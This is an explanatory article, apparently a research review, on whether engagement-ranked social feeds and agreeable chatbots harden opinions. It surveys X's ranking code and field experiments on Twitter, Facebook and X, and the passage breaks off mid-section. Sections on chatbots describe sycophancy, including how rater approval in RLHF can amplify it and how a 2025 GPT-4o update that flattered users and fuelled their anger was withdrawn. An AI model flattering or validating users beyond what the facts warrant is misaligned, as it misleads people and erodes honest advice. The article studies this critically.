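# How Agreeable Chatbots and Recommender Feeds Affect Disagreement and Compromise

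## What feeds and chatbots do, and what is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos or articles for each user, usually by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, reply to, click on or otherwise act on each item. Social media feeds on X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and similar platforms work this way. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes new text in reply to a person's messages. Researchers have asked whether feeds and chatbots narrow what people see, harden their beliefs, or make them less willing to compromise.

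The older worry is that feeds create echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold, which reinforces those views. A newer worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the situation warrant.

Chatbots have quickly become common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. The main uses are searching for information and doing tasks at work. One in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support, and among adults under 30 the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure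 of 12% for US teenagers who seek personal support from chatbots. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, though someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

Requests for personal advice are a small share of a very large number of conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it reported that users asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of them. Of those requests, 12% concerned relationships, a topic on which Claude gave sycophantic answers more often than average. Relationship requests therefore made up some 4,500 conversations, or about 0.7% of the sample. These figures do not contradict Pew's, because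 Anthropic measured shares of conversations rather than shares of people, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

### How a feed is built

X is an unusually well-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, whom the software finds through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. A ranking model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, fifteen probabilities in all. The software multiplies each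 probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The software then lowers the scores of some posts. With the code's default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) of its score. Further filters can remove spam and violent material, and the software finally mixes the top posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

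The ranking of posts depends heavily on the weights given to likes and replies. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a provocative political post, the chances are 3% for a like and 4% for a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to the post's 0.07. According to notes that accompanied Twitter's 2023 code, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. At that ratio the political post ranks higher, with 1.11 to the photograph's 0.37. Nobody outside the company knows the present ratio. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the 2025 code are set to a default of zero, with the working values stored elsewhere.

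No term in the sum represents the user's agreement with a post. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or ranking input in the public code that uses the label. A feed that favours posts the user agrees with most likely does so because the user tends to engage with them. The sum can also favour posts that enrage the user, if they draw replies.

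A person's behaviour affects both which posts are considered for their next feed and how those posts are ranked. In the notes to a newer release of its code, from May 2026, X (2026) explains that some candidate posts come from accounts the user follows. To find others, the software converts the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. The ranking model also uses that history. A reply that attacks a post is still recorded as a reply. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which lower a post's ranking.

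This loop makes causes hard to separate. Selective exposure, people's tendency to seek out information that fits what they believe, occurs with or without software. A user who follows only like-minded accounts will have a one-sided feed even if the software lists posts strictly by time. The feed alone cannot show how much of its slant came from the ranking and how much from the user.

### How approval can train a chatbot to agree

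A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), trainers then show the model a broad set of ideal answers. Next, they have it write its own answers, score these with several "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals track correctness or safety, and others track whether people like the answer.

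The last kind often comes from human raters who compare two answers and pick the better one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters lean towards agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the standard model of such comparisons, which statisticians call Bradley-Terry, each answer has a numerical reward, and the gap between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

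probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the untrained model agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons, which are odds of 1.5 to 1. Training then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. The model agrees 39% of the time if β is 1 and 59% of the time if β is 3, so a mild preference among raters can make agreement the model's usual response.

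The formula also works in the other direction. If raters prefer corrections, harder training makes the model less sycophantic, and if the untrained model never agrees with the error, training has no sycophancy to amplify. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pressed a wrong answer or doubted the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of many candidate answers made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. Approval training therefore teaches flattery only where agreement earns the higher reward, which in this test was a large minority of cases.

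In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because of its sycophancy. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback.

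Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy. The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but it does not establish how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI released several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

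Sycophancy is easiest to identify when a user makes a false factual claim, because the reply can be compared with the correct answer. Many conversations have no correct answer. A user who asks whether it was reasonable to skip a sister's wedding may get warm support, and no reference work will show that the support was excessive. Affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image in this way is called social sycophancy, as distinct from agreeing with a false factual claim. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that researchers have measured sycophancy in very different ways, from agreement with factual errors to endorsement of a user's conduct or politics. Two papers on sycophancy can therefore be studying different behaviour.

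Another difference is that feeds select posts that other people wrote, while chatbots write new text in reply to the user. A feed can bury or promote an opponent's post, but the opponent did not write it for this particular reader. A chatbot can build a case for the user's side of a quarrel from details that only the user supplied. The other party has no part in the exchange unless the user or the chatbot brings them in.

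### Four outcomes that can move separately

In an invented example, a baker named Ruth opposes her town's plan to replace the parking outside her shop with a cycle lane. At a public meeting, she shouted at Owen, a neighbour who campaigns for the plan.

Ruth's feed might start to carry posts by local cyclists. That raises her opposing-view exposure, which is how much a person sees or hears from people or sources who disagree with them. She may scroll past every post and think as she did before.

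Her own opinion is measured separately, by its extremity and its certainty. Attitude extremity is the distance of a stated opinion from the midpoint of the scale, so if she rates her support for the lane at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, her extremity is 30. Certainty is how sure she is of that opinion. After reading about a street where shops lost trade, she could become much surer and stay at 20. She could also switch from opposing the lane to supporting it at 80, and her extremity would still be 30. Measuring extremity depends on the scale having a true midpoint. Some surveys offer a neutral midpoint, while others leave it out and force people to choose a side, according to *Opinion dynamics*, a review of research on how opinions change (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

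Her feelings about the other camp can change while her opinion stays the same. She might learn that a car once hit Owen's daughter on that street, and warm to the cyclists without wanting the lane. In politics, researchers call dislike of the other side affective polarization. They often measure it as the gap between the warmth ratings, from 0 to 100, that people give their own party and the other one. The gap can widen because people dislike their opponents more, or only because they like their own side more.

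Finally, Ruth might accept a lane with a loading bay to settle the matter, even though she still thinks the plan is foolish and still cannot stand Owen. Or she could apologize for shouting and concede nothing about the lane. Studies of personal conflicts usually measure repair intention, which is a person's stated willingness to apologize, make the first move or change their behaviour. A stated intention is weaker evidence than an actual apology, and it differs from accepting a compromise on the issue itself.

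Convergence means that people who lean opposite ways end up closer together, and divergence means that they end up further apart, so measuring either requires data on both sides. Suppose Owen stands at 80 and Ruth at 20, which puts them 60 points apart. If Ruth moves to 30 and Owen to 90, she has become more moderate and he has become more extreme, but they are still 60 points apart.

### Reading the experiments

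Suppose people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel are less willing to apologize than people who do not. The chatbot may have made them less willing, or people in bitter quarrels may be more likely to consult one. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by assigning people to treatments at random. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the treatment.

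An effect is measured relative to a comparison condition, which is what the other group gets, such as no chat, an unrelated chat, a neutral chatbot or a challenging one. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. If the study had included only the sycophantic and challenging chatbots, a reader might have concluded that the sycophantic one made people more certain, although the challenging one could equally have made people less certain.

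Because studies use different scales, researchers often report a standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and two groups differ by 4, then d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would then outscore a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one on emotional support, with a d of 0.54, which corresponds to about 65% on the same measure.

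A rise in a percentage can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting value, and the two figures can differ widely. Pew's surveys put the share of US adults who use ChatGPT at 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, a rise of 10 percentage points, or 29%, since 10 is 29% of 34. Pew also changed the wording of the question between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise. The same distinction applies to opinion scales. If Ruth's support for the cycle lane goes from 20 to 22 on a 100-point scale, it has risen by two points, or 10%.

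## Changing whose posts people see on Twitter and Facebook

If echo chambers harden people's opinions, showing people more posts from the other side should soften those opinions. Research on personal contact between hostile groups gives this some support, since meeting members of another group can weaken stereotypes about it. Other research suggests the opposite, because people often argue mentally against what they disagree with and may end up more attached to their original view. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. Much of the early evidence for it came from surveys in which researchers corrected a false belief, and two later studies failed to reproduce the result. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions on Twitter, with much longer exposure to disagreement than a single correction.

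### A month of the other side's tweets

In October 2017, a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Each person rated their agreement with ten statements about policy, and Bail and colleagues combined the ratings into a position on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later, the researchers offered randomly chosen people in each group $11 to follow a bot, an automated account that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month. Democrats would get conservative messages and Republicans liberal ones, but the invitation did not mention this. The bots drew the messages at random from 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups.

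About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. Because people can follow an account without reading it, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the tweets. The bots also posted an animal picture twice a day and deleted the pictures before each quiz so that participants could not look up the answer.

At the end of the month, Republicans who had received the invitation were 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who had not. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects plausible given the data, of about 0.03 to 0.21 points. Invited Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal than uninvited ones, but the interval runs from roughly 0.07 points more liberal to 0.03 points more conservative, so the invitation may not have changed their views at all.

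Bail and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who actually took part. They put the shift at 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the bot throughout, 0.31 for those who answered some of the quiz questions correctly, and 0.60 for the 53 who answered all of them correctly. All three figures come from the same 0.12-point difference, so they aren't evidence that closer readers moved further. The method assumes that the invitation affected only the people in a given category, and in effect divides the overall difference by their share of the invited group, so a smaller category produces a larger estimate. For example, 121 of the 316 invited Republicans (38%) answered some questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 is about 0.31. The 0.60 estimate also requires that the bot had no effect on people who read only some of its tweets, which is hard to believe. The 0.12 figure is safer,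 and Bail and colleagues call it their most cautious estimate.

The difference between the parties is also less certain than it first appears. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Republicans moved away from the other side by 0.10 points more than Democrats did, with an interval from about zero to 0.20. Bail and colleagues had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backfire, and their data point in that direction but are not conclusive.

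They also could not establish what had pushed Republicans to the right. The bot added political messages to people's feeds, and seeing more politics of any kind might have had the same effect. It also showed Republicans messages from more women and members of ethnic minorities. The messages came mostly from prominent figures, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters, so a conservative might react differently to a Democratic neighbour than to a Democratic senator.

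### Free subscriptions to the other side's news

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) tested a gentler intervention on Facebook in February and March 2018. Levy recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook ads and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, typically HuffPost, MSNBC, The New York Times and Slate. Another saw buttons for conservative outlets such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and a control group saw none. Levy told participants that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives but paid nobody to do it. Once people subscribed, Facebook's ranking determined which of the outlets' posts appeared, and people could read the posts, ignore them or unsubscribe as usual.

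Of the participants offered outlets from the other side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. A browser extension, which 1,835 participants kept for at least two weeks, recorded the change in their feeds. During those two weeks, the offer of opposing outlets added an average of 31 posts from them, or about two a day. A typical control participant saw 2,335 posts of all kinds in the same period. The recorded figures are underestimates because the extension worked only on computers. The offer also increased visits to the opposing outlets' own websites by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3 in two weeks.

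The offer of like-minded outlets added twice as many posts (64). To find out why, Levy split exposure into three factors:

posts seen from an outlet = subscribed or not × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

The largest part of the gap arose because Facebook gave opposing outlets a smaller share of the feed even after people had subscribed to them. As on X, the ranking responded to past behaviour, and people had generally engaged more with their own side. Levy does not think the software ranked posts by ideology. There was also weaker evidence that people offered subscriptions to opposing outlets used Facebook slightly less, which would give the company a commercial reason to filter those outlets' posts.

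About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants completed a final survey. Levy measured affective polarization with a five-item index, which included the usual gap in warmth ratings and a question about whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. The index was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who took up the offer, Levy estimated a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The corresponding reductions in the warmth gap alone were 0.58 and 0.96 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and both were only marginally significant.

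Those effects are very small, and the difference could come from opposing news reducing hostility or from like-minded news increasing it. The comparison with the control group suggests that opposing news accounted for most of the difference. However, 49% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 46% of each treatment group. When Levy allowed for the worst-case pattern of dropouts, the range of possible effects for each treatment included zero.

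Opinions on political issues and politicians barely differed between people who got the liberal offer and people who got the conservative one. The estimated difference was 0.005 standard deviations, and the top of its confidence interval was 0.8% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy's preferred explanation is that participants learned some of the other side's arguments and came to see its positions as more reasonable, but didn't find the arguments important enough to change their minds.

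### Why one study found hardening and the other less hostility

Bail and colleagues reported people's positions on policy, while Levy found an effect on how people felt about the other party. These can change separately, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The two experiments disagree about policy opinions. Levy tested whether people's opinions had moved away from the outlets they were offered and found no evidence that they had. Levy points to how each experiment delivered opposing views as a possible explanation. The Twitter bots shared posts by opinion leaders, who may annoy people more than a news outlet does. Bail and colleagues also paid participants to keep following the bots, asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking so that the tweets would appear, and quizzed them every week. On Facebook, a conservative who strongly disliked MSNBC could decline to subscribe to it.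 If backfire mainly affects people who would normally avoid the other side, paying them to read it would reveal an effect that voluntary subscriptions would not.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform, length and dose, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Chance may also have contributed, because Bail and colleagues analysed 542 Republicans and the low end of their interval is close to zero.

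It would matter a great deal for the design of feeds if distant opinions did repel people. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, worked out the consequences in a simulation of 200 people with opinions between −1 and 1. A post less than 0.3 away from a person's opinion attracts them. A post between 0.3 and 0.9 away has no effect, and anything further away repels them. A person at 0.5 would therefore move towards a post at 0.3, ignore one at 0 and recoil from one at −0.6. Once the population has split into two equal camps at distance y on either side of the midpoint, each camp moves outward at this speed:

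speed = 2 × α × λ × η × p × y

Here α is how readily opinions change in general, λ is the share of attention that goes to the platform, η is the strength of the repulsion and p is the share of the feed that comes from the other camp. A feed that ignores opinions has a p of 0.5. With Araújo's settings and camps at 0.5 and −0.5, a feed that favours similar opinions has a p of about 0.018, so the camps separate about 28 times more slowly. By the end of the simulations, people were at the ends of the scale under the feed that ignored opinions, an average distance of 1.00 from the midpoint, compared with 0.79 under the feed that favoured similar ones. Without the repulsion, the feed that ignored opinions brought people together, while the other preserved echo chambers.

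In this model, an echo chamber can protect people from polarization or cause it, depending on one assumption about how they react to distant opinions. Araújo calls the evidence for that assumption mixed. Some studies that follow social networks over time support it, but controlled laboratory experiments have found little evidence for it.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later ran much larger experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis, Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no pay from Meta.

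Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* by measuring how one-sided ordinary feeds were. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of US adult users, and used the audiences of Pages and groups to estimate theirs. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from opposing ones. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was political.

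The researchers then divided 23,377 volunteers at random into two groups. From September 24 to December 23, the software pushed down everything from like-minded sources in one group's feeds, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. It left the other group's feeds alone. The changes in the feeds were large, and those in attitudes were close to zero:

| Outcome in Nyhan and colleagues | Ordinary feed | Fewer like-minded posts | Difference in standard deviations |
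|---|---|---|---|
| Views from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.77 (95% interval −0.80 to −0.75) |
| Views from opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Views from sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Views of uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
| Seven attitude measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity | | | each within ±0.03 (equivalence bounds ±0.1) |
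| Voting and rating candidates in line with one's ideology | | | 0.056 (equivalence bounds 0.001 to 0.111) |

The equivalence bounds mark how large an effect could be and still fit the data. From these, Nyhan and colleagues concluded that they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on all eight attitude measures. The least precise estimate, for voting and candidate ratings, suggested that people became slightly more loyal to their side after seeing less content from it, but it was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They also checked 272 results for subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people with especially one-sided feeds, and none was significant after a similar adjustment.

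When the experiment reduced posts from participants' own side, posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than posts from opposing sources did. The average participant went from about 55 views a day of posts from opposing sources to about 71. If about 7% of those 16 extra posts concerned politics, as in the median user's feed, the experiment added about one political post a day from the other side, compared with 24 from Bail and colleagues' bots.

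Participants' behavior also partly counteracted the change. They clicked on, liked and commented on like-minded posts less in total because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to respond to each one they saw. They also became slightly less likely to respond to each post from an opposing source.

On most measures, the null result is compatible with a small effect like Levy's, since 0.03 standard deviations is well within the bounds. But Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their study could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019, so it would probably have detected a change the size of Levy's. This does not refute Levy's result, because Levy added opposing news outlets to people's feeds, whereas this experiment mostly replaced like-minded friends and groups with sources of no clear leaning.

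Two companion experiments changed the feed without targeting either political side. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, this experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with this feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less incivility and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, their political knowledge, opinions on issues and affective polarization did not change significantly.

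The other experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), also led by Guess, removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events afterwards, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

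According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the three Facebook experiments had effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with confidence intervals of about 0.03 on either side. A later paper from the same project as the experiments, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated among some users and again found no effects on attitudes.

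### The emergency changes during the study

Around the election in late 2020, Meta introduced temporary emergency measures on Facebook to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds of the control group in the chronological feed experiment. The experiment found more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, but Bagchi and colleagues argued that this does not show that Facebook's ranking protects people from such content when no emergency measures are in place.

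Guess and colleagues had described their results as findings about the 2020 election and a three-month study period. The comparison still holds within those limits, because random assignment let the experiment measure the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running at the time. The objection is to applying the result to other times.

The emergency measures may also have affected the attitude results. If they made the ranked feed milder than usual, a chronological feed had less harm to undo, and the same experiment in a quieter year might have produced a larger difference. It might also have produced none, and there is no way to tell from the 2020 data.

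### What three months can and cannot rule out

The 2020 experiments are strong evidence that ranking like-minded posts lower, or switching to a chronological feed, does not make users noticeably less polarized within weeks. The samples were large enough to reveal even a modest change.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether social media polarized people in the first place. Most participants had used Facebook for years before the experiment began, so any effect of that use on their opinions had already occurred in both groups. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between older and newer users, but they say that longer experiments and studies of new users are still needed. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, researchers who ran a later experiment on X suspected that first exposure to a ranked feed has a lasting effect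 that turning the ranking off does not undo.

Some answers also came after only six weeks of the altered feed, rather than the full three months, because the surveys that measured attitudes ran from November 4 to 18 and from December 9 to 23. All the answers came during or just after a bitter presidential contest, when opinions may be especially hard to shift. People were also hearing about politics from television and friends. When only one person's feed changes, her friends can still pass on what they saw in theirs, so an experiment on individuals can't show everything that would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed.

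The researchers reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. Removing some might do little good even if adding more would do harm.

An effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations is tiny compared with the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States, which the Integrity Institute puts at 1.1 standard deviations. But the Institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test the theory that years of social media greatly increased polarization across the country, because a brief change to one person's feed could have only a small effect even if that theory were true. It also finds other reasons to doubt the theory. One, which Levy cites, is that the pattern of polarization across demographic groups does not suggest that the internet was the main cause.

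All these experiments changed the source of posts more than their tone. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) starts from a different hypothesis, that feeds increase hostility by showing people polarizing content. If so, a post's content could matter more than its source's political leaning. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention hardly tested this, because uncivil posts were already rare in the control group's feeds, and the intervention lowered their share by only about a third of a percentage point.

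## Switching and reordering the feed on X

Participants in the 2020 Facebook experiment with a chronological feed were already used to the ranked feed, so researchers could measure only the effect of turning ranking off. On X, researchers could also measure the effect of turning it on. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and "Following", which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation.

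### Turning the algorithm on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a final survey. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed that survey.

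Of these, 1,206 started on the chronological feed. Comparing those who had to switch with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| Outcome in Gauthier and colleagues | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
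|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 42.5%, against 37.8% for those who stayed (+4.7 points; 95% interval 0.7 to 8.7) | 44.3%, against 43.3% (+0.9, not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 25.2%, against 19.6% (+5.5 points; 0.8 to 10.2) | 22.4%, against 23.4% (−1.0, not significant) |
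| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 40.9%, against 33.4% (+7.4 points; 1.8 to 13.0) | 40.2%, against 41.0% (−0.8, not significant) |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.) On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

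The asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off looks real. If turning it off simply reversed its effect, people should have become about 0.12 standard deviations more liberal, but the published figures imply that a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. This comparison is needed because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ, especially when one group is three times as large as the other.

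Turning the algorithm on or off did not change people's party loyalties or their feelings about the two parties, although their opinions on current issues moved. The estimated effects on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization were −0.004 standard deviations for turning the algorithm on and 0.002 for turning it off.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved the two sides further apart on these issues without making them dislike each other more.

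### How follows could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow different accounts, which continue to shape their feed after they turn the algorithm off. To investigate, they asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Several hundred people did so, and a language model labelled the posts.

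The process starts with the algorithm adding posts by political activists, whose share of posts rose from 21.5% in the chronological feeds to 27.3% in the algorithmic feeds. News organizations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The algorithm promoted both conservative and liberal activists, but the overall share of conservative posts rose more (from 14.6% to 17.1%) than that of liberal posts (from 32.0% to 33.0%).

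Some users then follow the activists they discover. People who turned the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow a larger number of liberal activists, even though the algorithm had promoted those too.

Once a user follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues could check this because the extension saved both feeds, regardless of which one a person used. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher among people who had turned the algorithm on than among people who had never left the chronological feed.

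Turning the algorithm off leaves a user's follows in place. Participants who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one followed much the same accounts at the end as those who stayed. They would have kept seeing activists the algorithm had introduced to them months or years earlier, and so had little reason to change their minds.

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the last one. The researchers randomized feeds rather than follows, so they cannot tell how much of the change in opinion came from the newly followed accounts. They also did not ask the people who had turned the algorithm on to turn it off again. Their evidence for persistence comes from other people, who had used the algorithm before the study began. Someone persuaded by a post in July may also still agree with it in September without any reminder.

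The two groups had chosen their own starting feeds. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people chose and how they reacted to new posts.

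Conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The share was 9.3% versus 5.4% for Democrats, and 54.2% versus 52.4% for Republicans and Independents. The algorithm therefore showed Democrats somewhat more posts from the other side, which does not fit a simple picture of an echo chamber.

### What this explains about Facebook

Turning off the ranking on X did not change users' political opinions, and Guess and colleagues had found the same on Facebook. But years of ranking may already have shaped whom Facebook users followed, and a chronological feed would still have shown posts from those accounts. If so, the Facebook result is weak evidence about the effect of first turning the ranking on.

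Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook and so stopped seeing posts from accounts they followed. Political polarization fell in one experiment in 2018. In another, during the 2020 election, support for Trump seemed to fall, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Persistent follows mainly help explain one outcome, opinions on policy, in one of the Facebook experiments. They explain the other Facebook results less well. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention also showed participants less from sources they had chosen to follow, and opinions still did not change. Affective polarization did not change on X in either direction, so the X and Facebook results do not conflict on that outcome.

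The two platforms also differed in their owners, their users and how much political content they carried. Several outside researchers praised the X experiment but doubted that its results would apply elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra said the findings apply only to X and seven weeks was too short to measure the effects of years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that X keeps changing its algorithm and that the study included only people who already used the platform regularly.

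Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argued that the algorithm promotes whatever draws attention, which was more conservative content in the United States in 2023. In another country it might favour the left. Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking input for ideology in X's public code, although they examined the 2025 version. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt need not reflect his views.

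### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once, including the share of entertainment, news and politics. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

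The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The software treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

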